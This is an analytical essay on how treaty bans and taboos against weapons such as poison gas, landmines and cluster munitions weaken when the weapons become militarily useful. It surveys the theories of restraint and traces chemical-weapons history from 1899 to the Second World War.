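# How weapons taboos erode when new technology makes banned weapons militarily useful

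## What weapons taboos are and which weapons are banned

Most of the world's states have agreed by treaty to give up certain weapons, among them poison gas, germ weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster bombs. Some of these weapons are also subject to a taboo, a conviction shared by governments and publics that using them would be so shameful that no leader should even consider it. But a weapon that armies gave up in one decade can become cheaper, more effective or easier to excuse in another, which raises the question of whether the ban will hold.

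Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026, all citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Arms Control Association, in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, called this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Poland then announced that it might make such mines and lay them along its borders. The treaty's president expressed regret in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Convention President on Announcement of Potential Production and Deployment of Anti-Personnel Mines*.

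### Norm, taboo, tradition and law

Several words for restraint have different meanings, though writers on this subject use them interchangeably. It matters a good deal which one fits a given weapon.

A norm is a shared standard of what states ought to do, and it can survive even when governments break it. For example, the United States never joined the treaty against cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over an area, so no treaty barred the Biden administration from sending them to Ukraine, but the decision was still controversial. *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* (Irregular Warfare Initiative, 2026) observes that leaders who choose such weapons often have to defend them to sceptical audiences as necessary or exceptional. This is a normative cost, which is what a user loses because others, or its own people, condemn the weapon.

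A weapons taboo is a norm so strong that leaders treat using the weapon as unthinkable and don't weigh its benefits. The standard example is the taboo on nuclear weapons, and the standard account of it is Nina Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005). In 1956 the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Arthur Radford, predicted that nuclear use "would become accepted throughout the world" once other countries had the bomb. Several of his colleagues agreed. Tannenwald argues that half a century later, battlefield uses that some American officials had once found plausible had become practically unthinkable.

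Absoluteness, unthinkingness and taken-for-grantedness separate a taboo of this kind from an ordinary norm. Absoluteness means that the rule has no exceptions. In *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (2024), the political scientist Joshua Schwartz summarises Tannenwald's earlier work as describing an unconditional prohibition whose violation people find too loathsome to contemplate. Unthinkingness means that leaders never consider the option when making decisions. Taken-for-grantedness means that everyone else no longer expects anyone to give reasons for ruling it out. Tannenwald adds that a taboo refers to danger, carries an expectation of awful or uncertain consequences, and has a bright line, so that any violation puts the world in a new situation.

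This is a demanding standard, and by Tannenwald's own account nuclear weapons don't meet all of it. The nuclear powers are allowed to own the weapons and prepare openly to use them, and their officers routinely plan nuclear strikes, which is odd for a taboo. Politicians and generals were also talking of a taboo in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any record of restraint. Tannenwald answers that a taboo consists partly of people's belief that it exists, and that this belief shapes what they do. That seems right, though it makes a taboo hard to distinguish from talk about one. Tannenwald therefore looks for evidence in institutions and behaviour as well as in speech.

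A tradition of non-use is a habit of restraint sustained by precedent and self-interest, and it is weaker than a taboo. If the non-use of nuclear weapons is such a tradition, each nuclear power holds back because the others do and because it would regret the precedent if it didn't. The Vietnam War doesn't settle whether the restraint is a taboo or a tradition. The United States used no nuclear weapons there, and fear of retaliation from an enemy that had none can't explain why, but worry about precedent still could. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, think scholars have exaggerated the opposition between the two, and they are content to use "taboo" as shorthand for a strong aversion. Others, including Schwartz, doubt that the public holds any nuclear taboo at all.

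A legal ban, unlike a taboo, is a treaty obligation. It binds only state parties, meaning states that have joined the treaty, and only until they leave. Russia never joined the mine treaty, so it does not violate that treaty by laying mines in Ukraine. Bans and taboos can exist without each other. Tannenwald wrote in 2005 that international law explicitly prohibited the use of chemical weapons but not of nuclear ones. The World Court had advised in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not reach a definite conclusion about a state defending its very survival. A 2017 treaty has since banned nuclear weapons outright for the states that join it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

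A norm can also have the support of states that are not legally bound by it. On 1 December 2025, 131 states voted for the UN General Assembly's yearly resolution in support of the cluster munitions treaty, with 2 against and 41 abstaining. The treaty had 112 parties. According to the official background sheet of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), twenty states that have never joined the treaty have voted for the resolution every year since 2021.

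### Military utility

A weapon's military utility is what it adds over the best lawful alternative, for a given army in a given fight. Deadliness is a poor guide to it. An air force could bring down a bridge with a nuclear warhead, killing everyone for some distance around, or with one accurate conventional bomb, so the warhead has next to no military utility for that job. Tannenwald points out that in larger bombing campaigns, enough conventional bombs can do as much total damage as nuclear weapons, even though nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive per pound and per weapon. The nuclear weapons' advantage is that they do the damage faster and with fewer weapons.

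By this definition, a banned weapon's utility can change even if the weapon itself does not. It falls when engineers improve a lawful weapon that does the same job, a process called substitution, and rises when lawful options run short. A minefield may add little for a large army with plenty of troops and artillery, but a lot for a small one with a long border to watch.

A weapon's usefulness and its acceptability are separate. The Irregular Warfare Initiative article illustrates this with cluster munitions, which are an efficient way to hit troops spread over a wide area, and shows that arguments about whether a weapon is appropriate are often independent of whether it works. Under an ordinary norm, a government weighs the weapon's usefulness against the consequences of breaking the norm. Under a true taboo, it does not weigh them at all, which is the main reason to distinguish the two terms.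 If gas or germs are under a taboo, a more effective version should tempt almost no one. If they are restricted only by a norm or a tradition, every improvement in the weapon strengthens the case for using it, and the consequences of breaking the ban must become more serious for the ban to remain as strong.

### The treaties

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has 193 member states. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists 189 parties to the biological weapons treaty in *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Universalization* page lists 162 parties, down from 166 before five states left and Lebanon joined. The figure for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 191, is older and less official. It comes from *Becoming the largest weapon control treaty*, a 2015 article on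 The Trench, a specialist website.

| Weapon and treaty | Date (in force) | What it bans | Parties | Main states outside | Exit | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical: Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 (1997) | Development, production, stockpiling, use | 193 | Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan; Israel signed only | 90 days' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | OPCW inspections and investigations |
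| Biological: Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 (1975) | Development, production, acquisition, stockpiling; use by later agreement | 189 | Israel; Egypt and Syria signed only | Three months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | Yearly reports; complaints to the UN Security Council |
| Mines: Mine Ban Treaty | 1997 (1999) | Use, production, stockpiling, transfer of victim-activated mines | 162 | China, India, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea, United States | Six months' notice; no effect during a war | Yearly reports |
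| Cluster: Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2008 (2010) | Use, production, stockpiling, transfer | 112 | China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine, United States | Six months' notice; no effect during a war | Yearly reports; requests for clarification |
| Nuclear: NPT | 1968 (1970) | Acquisition, for all but five states; no ban on use | 191 (2015) | India, Israel, Pakistan; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 | Three months' notice, citing "extraordinary events" | Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency |

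"Victim-activated" means that the injured person sets off the mine, for instance by stepping on it. This feature defines a banned mine, so the ban does not cover a mine that a soldier fires by remote command.

Nearly every state has renounced chemical and biological weapons, but several of the largest military powers have not joined the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2025) lists most of Russia's European neighbours as non-members, and Lithuania has also been outside the treaty since March 2025. Norway is the only party among the European states that share a land border with Russia. Many of these non-member governments stayed out long before 2022, so the pattern probably reflects a long-standing judgement about the threat from Russia.

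To leave the chemical, biological or nuclear treaty, a state must declare that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The mine and cluster munition treaties require only an explanation, but a state that is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the conflict ends. A government that thinks it may need mines therefore has a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine was already at war, so it had no quick lawful way to leave the mine treaty.

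Only the chemical convention has its own standing organisation, the OPCW, with inspectors to check compliance. Member states declare their relevant sites, OPCW teams visit them, any party can request a challenge inspection, and the organisation investigates alleged use. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student delegates, describes these steps. The biological convention has nothing comparable. Its first article doesn't mention use, which the 1925 Geneva Protocol had already prohibited, but the parties declared in 1996 that they regard use as a violation, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. Parties are supposed to file yearly reports on their laboratories and defence programmes. As of September 2025, the most that had ever done so in a year was 113, about 60 per cent of the members, according to the United Nations' *Convention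 on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background document by the convention's four-person support unit. The cluster convention's reporting rate in 2025 was also 60 per cent.

Talks on stronger mechanisms for the Biological Weapons Convention, including verification, were still under way in August 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), by the long-time observer Richard Guthrie, reported that negotiators had settled or nearly settled most of the text and had five working days of talks left, scheduled for December. Italy's ambassador warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

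### Signs of erosion

Erosion is the weakening of a norm. Its four signs are that armies use the weapon more, states withdraw from the treaty, governments interpret the treaty's bans more narrowly, and violations go unpunished. These signs needn't appear together, and each is easy to misread.

More use is the obvious sign that a taboo is eroding, but it matters who the user is. In September 2026 Mines Action Canada (2026), summarising that year's *Cluster Munition Monitor*, reported that Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine had all used cluster munitions in the period under review. None was a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The same summary records no confirmed use by any state party since joining. So the treaty was holding among its members while the wider norm weakened outside it.

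Withdrawals from weapons treaties are hard to interpret. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. A government that withdraws has decided it can bear the criticism, which is a bad sign for the norm. But it has also taken the trouble to leave openly instead of cheating, which suggests it does not consider the rule meaningless.

Reading a treaty more narrowly draws less attention than leaving it, because the state remains a party and claims to respect the treaty. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would suspend its obligations under the mine treaty until the end of its war with Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) objected that the treaty allows no suspension. The other parties agreed that December, and Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* records their conclusion that the obligations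 apply at all times, including during armed conflict. If they had let Ukraine's claim pass, the ban would in practice have applied only in peacetime.

Unpunished violations may damage a taboo the most, since they reduce the stigma for the next user. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later attributed several chemical attacks to its air force. Other governments' responses to those attacks affect the norm at least as much as the attacks themselves.

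That is also why a norm can survive being broken. A norm is a belief about how states ought to act, so violations alone do not refute it. Tannenwald likewise places the nuclear taboo in the belief about non-use rather than in non-use itself. The norm's strength after a violation therefore shows in how states respond. A user that hides the attack, denies it or pleads special circumstances still acknowledges the rule. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way in its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, saying that a state that breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within it confirms the rule more than it weakens it. The norm is in real trouble when users stop offering excuses and other states stop asking for them.

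New members are also evidence that the taboo survives, though treaty officials tend to rely heavily on them. When Lebanon joined the mine treaty on 1 May 2026, the convention's president said that the stigma against mines "endures and continues to grow" (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty, Reinforcing International Norm in Challenging Times*, 2026). The claim that the stigma endures is defensible, but the claim that it is growing is hard to reconcile with a net loss of four parties, especially since the states that left were the ones that most expected to need the weapon.

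A taboo is more fragile than a norm because it can weaken before anyone uses the weapon. It starts to weaken when ministers openly discuss the weapon's advantages and drawbacks, though a strong norm may still remain afterwards. By this standard, the mine ban was not a taboo on NATO's eastern edge by 2025, because five governments had publicly weighed it against the threat from Russia and decided to leave the treaty.

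## Theories of why banned weapons go unused

The five governments that left the Mine Ban Treaty weighed the military benefits of mines against the drawbacks of leaving. Many banned weapons never get that much consideration, and scholars disagree about why. Some think armies ignore these weapons because they have little use for them or fear retaliation. Others credit the taboo, the habits of the armed services, or the way a leader resolves a clash between two duties. Each explanation leads to a different forecast of what happens when a banned weapon improves.

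### Low utility and fear of retaliation

The simplest explanation is that gas is of little use to the armies that could most easily make it. ACOUP's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), an essay by the military historian Bret Devereaux, argues that strong modern armies hide, spread out and keep moving because modern firepower destroys whatever stays put. Gas mostly harms people who stay put, so it adds little against such an army. Devereaux notes that the few governments that have fallen back on chemical weapons don't have top-flight militaries. The official British history of the First World War concluded in a footnote, quoted in a commentary from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, that gas "made war uncomfortable … to no purpose."

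Allison and Herzog (2019) give a more careful version of this argument in *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*. Gas works best against people who are crowded together, fixed in place and unprotected. Those conditions existed in the trenches of the First World War and on the long static front of the Iran–Iraq War, but in few other wars between states. Armies have also acquired detectors, protective suits and antidotes.

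If banned weapons go unused only because of their low military utility, the bans themselves restrain almost no one. Armies would take up a banned weapon again soon after a technical change made it useful.

Fear of retaliation, like low military utility, explains restraint as the result of leaders' calculations. Deterrence can keep a government from using gas even when it thinks gas would help, because it expects the enemy to respond in kind. Allison and Herzog count Germany's restraint at Normandy in 1944 and Iraq's in the 1991 Gulf War among the cases where this fear mattered. If they are right, governments would use a banned weapon against enemies that can't retaliate or can't prove who attacked them, so making the weapon deadlier may weaken restraint less than making its user harder to identify.

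### Taboo

In their 1996 essay *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald argue that neither low utility nor deterrence is enough to explain why banned weapons go unused. They list wars in which armies refrained from using gas although they did not have to fear retaliation in kind, including the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Two of these examples are weaker, because American forces used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of chemical attacks in Afghanistan. Their nuclear examples are stronger. Britain didn't use nuclear weapons in the Falklands, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, although neither faced a nuclear-armed enemy.

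Price and Tannenwald's more interesting argument concerns why fear of retaliation restrained the use of gas in the Second World War but not bombing. Germany and Britain had good reason to fear fire raids on their cities and submarine attacks on their merchant ships, yet both carried out such attacks. Price and Tannenwald reason that something must already have singled out gas as the weapon whose first use would cross a line, and they trace this to law and public argument. Diplomats at The Hague banned asphyxiating shells in 1899, before anyone had developed one, so the ban can't have come from experience of gas failing in battle.

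Price and Tannenwald also reject the theory that banned weapons go unused because they have little military value. Officers argued for decades about the value of gas without settling the matter, and American wartime tests suggested it would work against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels. On this account, people assume the weapon was not worth using because nobody used it. Price and Tannenwald add that some apparently practical reasons for restraint depend on the taboo. The stigma was part of the reason some armies had prepared badly for gas warfare, and governments would never have looked for alternatives if gas had seemed as ordinary as grenades.

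The case against deterrence as an explanation is stronger than the case against low utility. In Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan, armies mostly fought scattered guerrillas rather than the crowded, immobile targets that Allison and Herzog describe. *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, counters that analysts have underestimated chemical weapons in counterinsurgency because they count deaths and overlook terror. The Pacific caves remain the best example for Price and Tannenwald, though even there the United States faced some risk of retaliation, because until Germany surrendered in May 1945, American use of gas in the Pacific could have given Germany a reason to use its own in Europe.

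They claim only that the weapons would have been used more without the taboo, which worked together with fear, poor preparation and luck. They describe both taboos as contested and unfinished, the chemical one more so than the nuclear. They also concede that they didn't study taboos that failed to appear. The armies of 1914 would have gained a great deal from a mutual ban on machine guns, but none emerged, so a taboo doesn't arise just because everyone would be better off with one.

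If a taboo is what restrains leaders, improving a banned weapon should not lead them to use it more, at least until officials begin to ask how it could help them.

### The habits of armed services

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro looked for the answer inside the military. His *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) compares how Britain and Germany treated three kinds of warfare that governments had tried to limit before the Second World War: gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships, and the bombing of civilians. Only the restraint on gas lasted. The strength of the treaties doesn't explain the difference, because both governments had accepted submarine rules in the 1930s that were at least as specific as the ban on gas.

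Legro's explanation is organisational culture, an armed service's settled beliefs about what sort of war it exists to fight. German submariners believed their job was to sink merchant ships, and the Royal Air Force had built itself around long-range bombing. Each service pressed for the freedom to fight as it had prepared to, and eventually got it. Neither the German nor the British army had built its plans around gas, which was a nuisance to train for and hindered a fast advance, so no powerful group of officers pushed to use it.

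If Legro is right, a technical improvement in a banned weapon may have no effect on its use for years. On his account, officers will not use a better weapon if it disrupts the way they want to fight, and they will demand one that suits their plans even when a clear treaty forbids it. A new branch of the armed forces, with its own budget and promotions, could matter more than any gain in the weapon's power.

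Price and Tannenwald reply that officers resist most new weapons at first but hardly ever reject them completely. They think the stigma turned ordinary reluctance into lasting refusal. That may be true of gas, but it doesn't explain why the submarine rules collapsed. Legro's account does explain it, though his evidence comes from only two countries in one war.

### A clash between duties

Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, starts from the individual leader and draws on psychological studies of trade-offs. Psychologists call something a protected value when a person refuses to trade it for ordinary gains, however large. Most people would be insulted by an offer of money to let a friend die. But if two friends were drowning and they had time to reach only one, the same people would choose, and would find the choice terrible but not shameful.

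Leaders who hold a weapons taboo refuse to break it for speed, savings or convenience, just as they would refuse to break it for money. But when breaking it would save their own soldiers' lives, they also have a duty to those soldiers, and using the weapon can feel like a tragic necessity. Dolan argues that this conflict can cancel the taboo's hold on an individual. The main evidence is General George Marshall's 1945 proposal to use chemical weapons against the Japanese.

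Under a taboo, the kind of benefit matters more than its size. Halving a banned weapon's price would tempt nobody who observed the taboo, but a weapon that promised to end a bloody war months early might tempt a conscientious general. The pressure to use a banned weapon can also rise without new technology, because a war is going badly. One general's proposal shows that the taboo can conflict with the wish to save lives, though not how often this happens. Some survey experiments test the idea on more people, though not on military commanders, by randomly varying how many soldiers an attack would save.

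### A simple decision rule

CSIS lists four things that restrain governments from using chemical weapons: taboos, norms, lack of benefit and deterrence. All of them except a true taboo fit into one inequality. A government uses the banned weapon if

U > R + N

where U is military utility, R is expected retaliation (the damage a response would do, multiplied by the chance that it comes), and N is normative cost.

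Suppose, using invented numbers on an arbitrary scale, that the banned weapon is worth 100 to an army for some job and the best lawful weapon is worth 60, so U is 40. The army thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that others will correctly blame it. Blame would bring retaliation, a loss of 40, and condemnation abroad, a loss of 20. Allowing for the 80 per cent chance, R is 32 and the expected loss from condemnation is 16. Disquiet among the army's own officers, who know what happened whatever outsiders believe, adds 4, so N is 20. R and N total 52, which is more than U, so the army holds back.

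| Change (invented numbers) | U | R | N | R + N | Use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 − 60 = 40 | 32 | 20 | 52 | No |
| Weapon's value rises from 100 to 120 | 60 | 32 | 20 | 52 | Yes |
| Chance of blame falls from 80% to 50% | 40 | 20 | 14 | 34 | Yes |
| Weapon looks more humane: condemnation abroad falls from 20 to 5, disquiet at home from 4 to 1 | 40 | 32 | 5 | 37 | Yes |
| Lawful alternative improves from 60 to 85 | 15 | 32 | 20 | 52 | No |

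Raising the weapon's value is the most obvious effect, and a shortage of lawful ammunition has the same result.

An army that escapes blame avoids retaliation and most of the condemnation, so a lower chance of blame reduces the risk of both. CSIS calls attribution critical to deterrence because nobody can punish an unidentified attacker. It also describes how an attacker can gain even after other governments have identified it. A government that makes many small attacks benefits from each, while outsiders size their response to the latest one. If ten attacks bring the attacker 6 units of benefit each, and only the tenth provokes a strike, which does it 40 units of harm, the attacker is still 20 units ahead before counting any normative cost, even though the strike looks harsh as a response to a single attack.

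People have long argued that a banned weapon might be more humane than the alternatives. According to the Cato Institute commentary, wounds from conventional weapons in the First World War were 10 to 12 times more likely to kill than those from gas, and some analysts afterwards, including Basil Liddell Hart, considered gas comparatively humane. Senator David Reed told the US Senate in the 1920s that a ban would force American troops to blow up or bayonet enemies they might otherwise have blinded for an hour. Price and Tannenwald point out that by the 1980s nobody made this argument. Iraq defended its use of gas as self-defence, never as humane, which they take as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger. They suspect that the nuclear taboo is vulnerable to this argument. Its core is the objection that nuclear weapons are disproportionately destructive, which would be harder to make against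 a very small, accurate warhead. The table probably understates the effect, too, since governments that feel less outrage are also less likely to retaliate.

Substitution works in the other direction. A better lawful weapon can greatly reduce the advantage of using the banned one, though improvements in the banned weapon can offset this. With the better lawful weapon, U is only 15, so the army would still hold back even if the banned weapon became both harder to trace and more humane in appearance, which would lower R + N to 23.5. If the banned weapon also improves to 120, U rises to 35. That is below the original R + N of 52 but just above the 34 that remains when blame becomes less likely.

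A norm against a weapon may itself lead to the development of a substitute. Price and Tannenwald say that the United States once relied on nuclear weapons to save money on conventional forces, and that the nuclear norm later pushed it to build precise conventional weapons that leaders could use. They are uneasy about the result because, in their account, the coalition's destruction of Iraq's electricity and water systems in 1991 led to vast numbers of civilian deaths without the stigma of nuclear use. A lawful substitute therefore isn't necessarily less harmful. It also helps only the armies that can afford it. If ACOUP is right that weaker armies are the ones that fall back on gas, a decade of progress in guided weapons might not reduce their temptation to use it.

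### Where a taboo departs from the rule

CSIS more or less treats a taboo as a very large N. It defines a taboo as a perception of costs so high that restraint follows naturally, and concludes that taboos become fragile when violators don't suffer those costs. Under that definition, the rule doesn't need to change.

A taboo in the stricter sense is different because people reject an option without weighing its costs and benefits. In the 1970s, arms controllers and energy-policy analysts in the United States heard a proposal to generate electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Price and Tannenwald quote Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, who recalled seeing the idea "unanimously dismissed without argument". The experts never considered its benefits, even though the plan involved no war or enemy. Twenty years earlier, President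 Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles had regarded public hostility to nuclear weapons as an obstacle to manage while they considered using them in Korea. Their reasoning fits the cost-benefit rule quite well.

This difference affects how restraint fails. A government that follows the rule responds to every change in U, R or N, so its restraint weakens gradually and outsiders can see it happening. A government under a taboo doesn't respond to these changes while the taboo lasts, or measure what it is giving up, so the weapon's utility could climb from 40 to 200 without anyone in office noticing. Whoever then raised the question would find an overwhelming case for use, and restraint might collapse all at once. This is a deduction from the definitions, not a historical finding, but it means that a long record of perfect restraint is less reassuring than it seems. Dolan's clash of duties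 could plausibly raise the question.

### Telling the theories apart

The rule's weakness is that nobody can observe N directly, so an analyst can always choose it after the event, low if the army used the weapon and high if it didn't. Price and Tannenwald make this complaint against their opponents, writing that "a rational story can be told about virtually any outcome in retrospect". But it applies equally to their own side, since a believer in taboos can explain any violation by saying that the taboo was weak there at the time.

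The remedy is to estimate N beforehand from evidence other than use, such as public opinion or how governments treated the last violator. If N is 20 and R is 32, as in the illustration, the army should start using the weapon once U passes 52. If U reaches 80 and the army still abstains, either the estimates were badly wrong or the army was not making this calculation.

There are too few cases to settle the question by counting them. Allison and Herzog were responding to a statistical analysis that credited the norm for the decline of chemical warfare between states. That analysis treated a dataset as containing 222 cases of chemical use, but the 222 entries were pairs of countries at war with each other. Chemical weapons were used in only 23 of the pairs, which came from just four wars, and 18 of the 23 came from the First World War. The end of trench warfare would be expected to reduce chemical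 use after 1918 even without a norm.

Records of decisions are more informative. If leaders decide by calculation, their records should estimate what the weapon would achieve and then reject it for fear of reprisal or outcry. If Legro is right, the files should show officers failing to ask for a weapon that civilians might have allowed, or insisting on one that a treaty forbade. Dolan's theory would gain support if advocates of use talked about what they owe their soldiers and hardly mentioned efficiency.

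A taboo is the hardest explanation to document. The best evidence for one is the absence of any record that officials considered using the weapon, but there may also be no record if the weapon was simply useless. Historians therefore need independent proof that it would have worked. For the Pacific war, American tests of gas against caves supply that proof, which is why Price and Tannenwald rely on them. But the tests are also a problem for the taboo explanation. Officers who test how well gas clears a cave are weighing its benefits, which a taboo in the strict sense would rule out, so something else must have restrained the US Army in 1945.

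## Chemical weapons from 1899 to the Iran–Iraq War

Poison gas has one of the longest records of any banned weapon. Governments outlawed it before anyone had developed a gas shell, used it on a huge scale, outlawed it again, and used it again, mostly against people who could not retaliate with gas. Bret Devereaux, in the ACOUP essay, argues that modern armies gave up gas because it did little for them, so the taboo was rarely tested. Richard Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, argues that the stigma kept gas from becoming an ordinary weapon. To judge between these explanations, it helps to examine what the army in each war expected to gain from gas, whether the enemy could retaliate, and how much condemnation hurt the army's side.

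### The Hague declaration and 1915

Russia, a farming country that feared the effect of industry on armaments, convened the Hague peace conference of 1899, according to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*. States that joined one of the conference's declarations promised not to use projectiles whose purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases. The promise applied only in wars between states that had joined, and it lapsed once a state that had not joined entered the fighting (Mattox 2020, *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*). Delegates accepted the declaration largely because they didn't expect it to matter.

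The United States refused to sign the 1899 Hague declaration against gas shells. Its naval delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, argued that a future weapon might prove decisive without causing needless suffering. Price (1995) records in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* that one member of the American commission noticed people starting to "attach odium" to its position. Gas shells therefore carried a faint stigma sixteen years before the first large gas attack.

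By early 1915, machine guns and quick-firing artillery had driven both sides on the Western Front into trenches. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the German General Staff, later wrote that ordinary weapons "often failed completely" against them, and that gas was a superior weapon which German industry could produce without much strain. On 22 April 1915 German troops released gas from cylinders near Ypres in Belgium. Because they had not used projectiles, Germany could claim that a declaration about projectiles did not cover the attack. German spokesmen also denied that gas was crueller than shattering men with howitzers. In *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism*, the legal historian Miloš Vec (2017) describes silence even among German scholars of international law, many of whom had grown up with the doctrine that military necessity could override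 the law.

Britain and France had the means to retaliate, and some Germans expected them to. The officer Rudolf Binding wrote in his diary that "the entire world will rage about it at first and then imitate us". A British corps commander, Sir Charles Ferguson, called gas cowardly but argued for copying it. Condemnation did Germany little harm once its accusers had adopted the same weapon.

Some restraint survived for a while. Price notes that France and Britain at first forbade their gunners to use certain highly lethal shells, and that France relaxed its rule only when Verdun looked critical in February 1916. By 1918, however, high commands had left decisions about gas shells to battlefield commanders, and soldiers regarded gas as one more nuisance of trench life, according to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. When the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) appealed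 against gas in February 1918, both sides questioned its motives. According to the ICRC's *Arms control over emerging technologies* (2019), the war left people doubting whether even a democracy could keep to its principles while fighting.

Devereaux points out that gas failed to break the stalemate, while tanks and new infantry tactics succeeded. But Falkenhayn could not have known that in April 1915. Armies act on what they expect a weapon to do, and a mistaken expectation was enough for Germany to break the rule.

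### The Geneva Protocol

The victors banned gas for Germany in the Treaty of Versailles but had no firm intention of giving it up themselves. Winston Churchill, then Britain's war secretary, complained in a 1919 memorandum of "this squeamishness about the use of gas" and strongly favoured using it against "uncivilised tribes", adding that the gas need not be deadly.

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts advised the delegates to treat gas like high explosive, forbidding its use against cities but not against troops. The American experts wanted no restrictions. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, overrode them and pushed through an absolute ban on using gas. The other delegations agreed because they thought the clause merely repeated earlier bans and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The treaty never came into force, but the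 negotiators of the 1925 Geneva Protocol reused its clause on gas.

Price and Tannenwald trace much of the pressure for a ban to a lobbying campaign that backfired. Chemical manufacturers wanted tariffs and the US Chemical Warfare Service wanted to survive peacetime budget cuts, so both spread alarming accounts of what gas could do to cities. Their opponents used the same accounts to argue for a ban. By 1926 the service was playing down the danger, and the president of the American Chemical Society blamed public opposition to gas on hysteria and propaganda.

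Devereaux argues that states succeed in banning weapons only after the great powers stop finding them useful. The 1920s don't fit this well. Many of the officers who knew gas best wanted to keep it, and an official American document stated that the country "would undoubtedly give up a material advantage" under a ban. General Amos Fries, who ran the Chemical Warfare Service, regarded disarmament as a communist plot. Moon's *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* (1996) recounts how Fries and his allies in Congress, the chemical profession and veterans' groups kept the Senate from ratifying the Geneva Protocol, which the United States did not join until 1975.

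The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas but not its production or storage. Most governments also attached reservations declaring that they would no longer be bound towards a state that broke the protocol first. In effect, they promised only not to use gas first, and they kept stocks so that they could retaliate.

### Ethiopia and China

Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36, although it had ratified the Geneva Protocol. Mussolini wanted a quick victory, and the Ethiopians had almost no protection and no gas of their own. Italians defended the attacks by arguing that Ethiopia was "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation" and so fell outside the rules, rather than by claiming that gas was humane. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, denounced the attacks. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions for the invasion, but it added none for the gas and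 lifted them all in July 1936.

American officers saw no lessons in a colonial war against a "totally unprepared enemy", and German assessments were similar. Other observers now expected gas to be routine in the next European war.

Wakabayashi's *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* shows that Japan's army began making gas secretly in 1929 and used it extensively in China. China could not reply in kind, and other governments mostly ignored the reports. They reacted very differently to Spain. In August 1936 *The Times* reported that government forces in the Spanish Civil War had used tear gas, and that the insurgents said they had gas too but refused to break international law by using it. Britain sent diplomats to investigate and to warn that using gas, even in reprisal, would have grave consequences. Price takes the contrast as evidence that the norm protected "civilised"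 countries more than others.

Two Japanese orders come close to a controlled comparison. According to the blog post *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (Far Outliers, 2005), Emperor Hirohito approved a request in July 1940 to let the army in southern China use gas. A year later, when Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, the army's chief of staff forbade it. Gas had not become less effective in the meantime, so military utility can't easily explain the change. The likeliest reason is that Western powers could retaliate. But those powers were also the "civilised" ones, so the orders are consistent with both fear of reprisal and Price's double standard.

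### Europe, 1939–45

Devereaux thinks armies in Europe kept gas in storage because it offered no worthwhile military advantage. The mobile, well-hidden armies Devereaux describes fight using what the political scientist Stephen Biddle calls the modern system. Armies that lack the equipment, training or trust in junior officers to fight that way dig in instead. Devereaux calls these static armies.

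Against a modern army, gas is less useful than high explosive. A mask and suit that cost less than a rifle can protect a soldier from gas, but nothing a soldier can wear will stop a large bomb. Gas can also obstruct the attacker's own advance. Static armies are much more vulnerable to gas, but a modern army can already beat them with conventional weapons. Gas is therefore useful only in wars between two static armies and for terrorizing civilians.

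Devereaux doubts that fear of retaliation was decisive in the Second World War, because the main belligerents had already escalated as far as they could. With German troops close to Moscow, Stalin was unlikely to refrain from using gas for moral reasons. Israel later fought several wars for its existence without using gas, though it seems to have had some. The Cold War superpowers spent decades looking for a way to use gas against each other and, in Devereaux's reading, concluded that there wasn't one.

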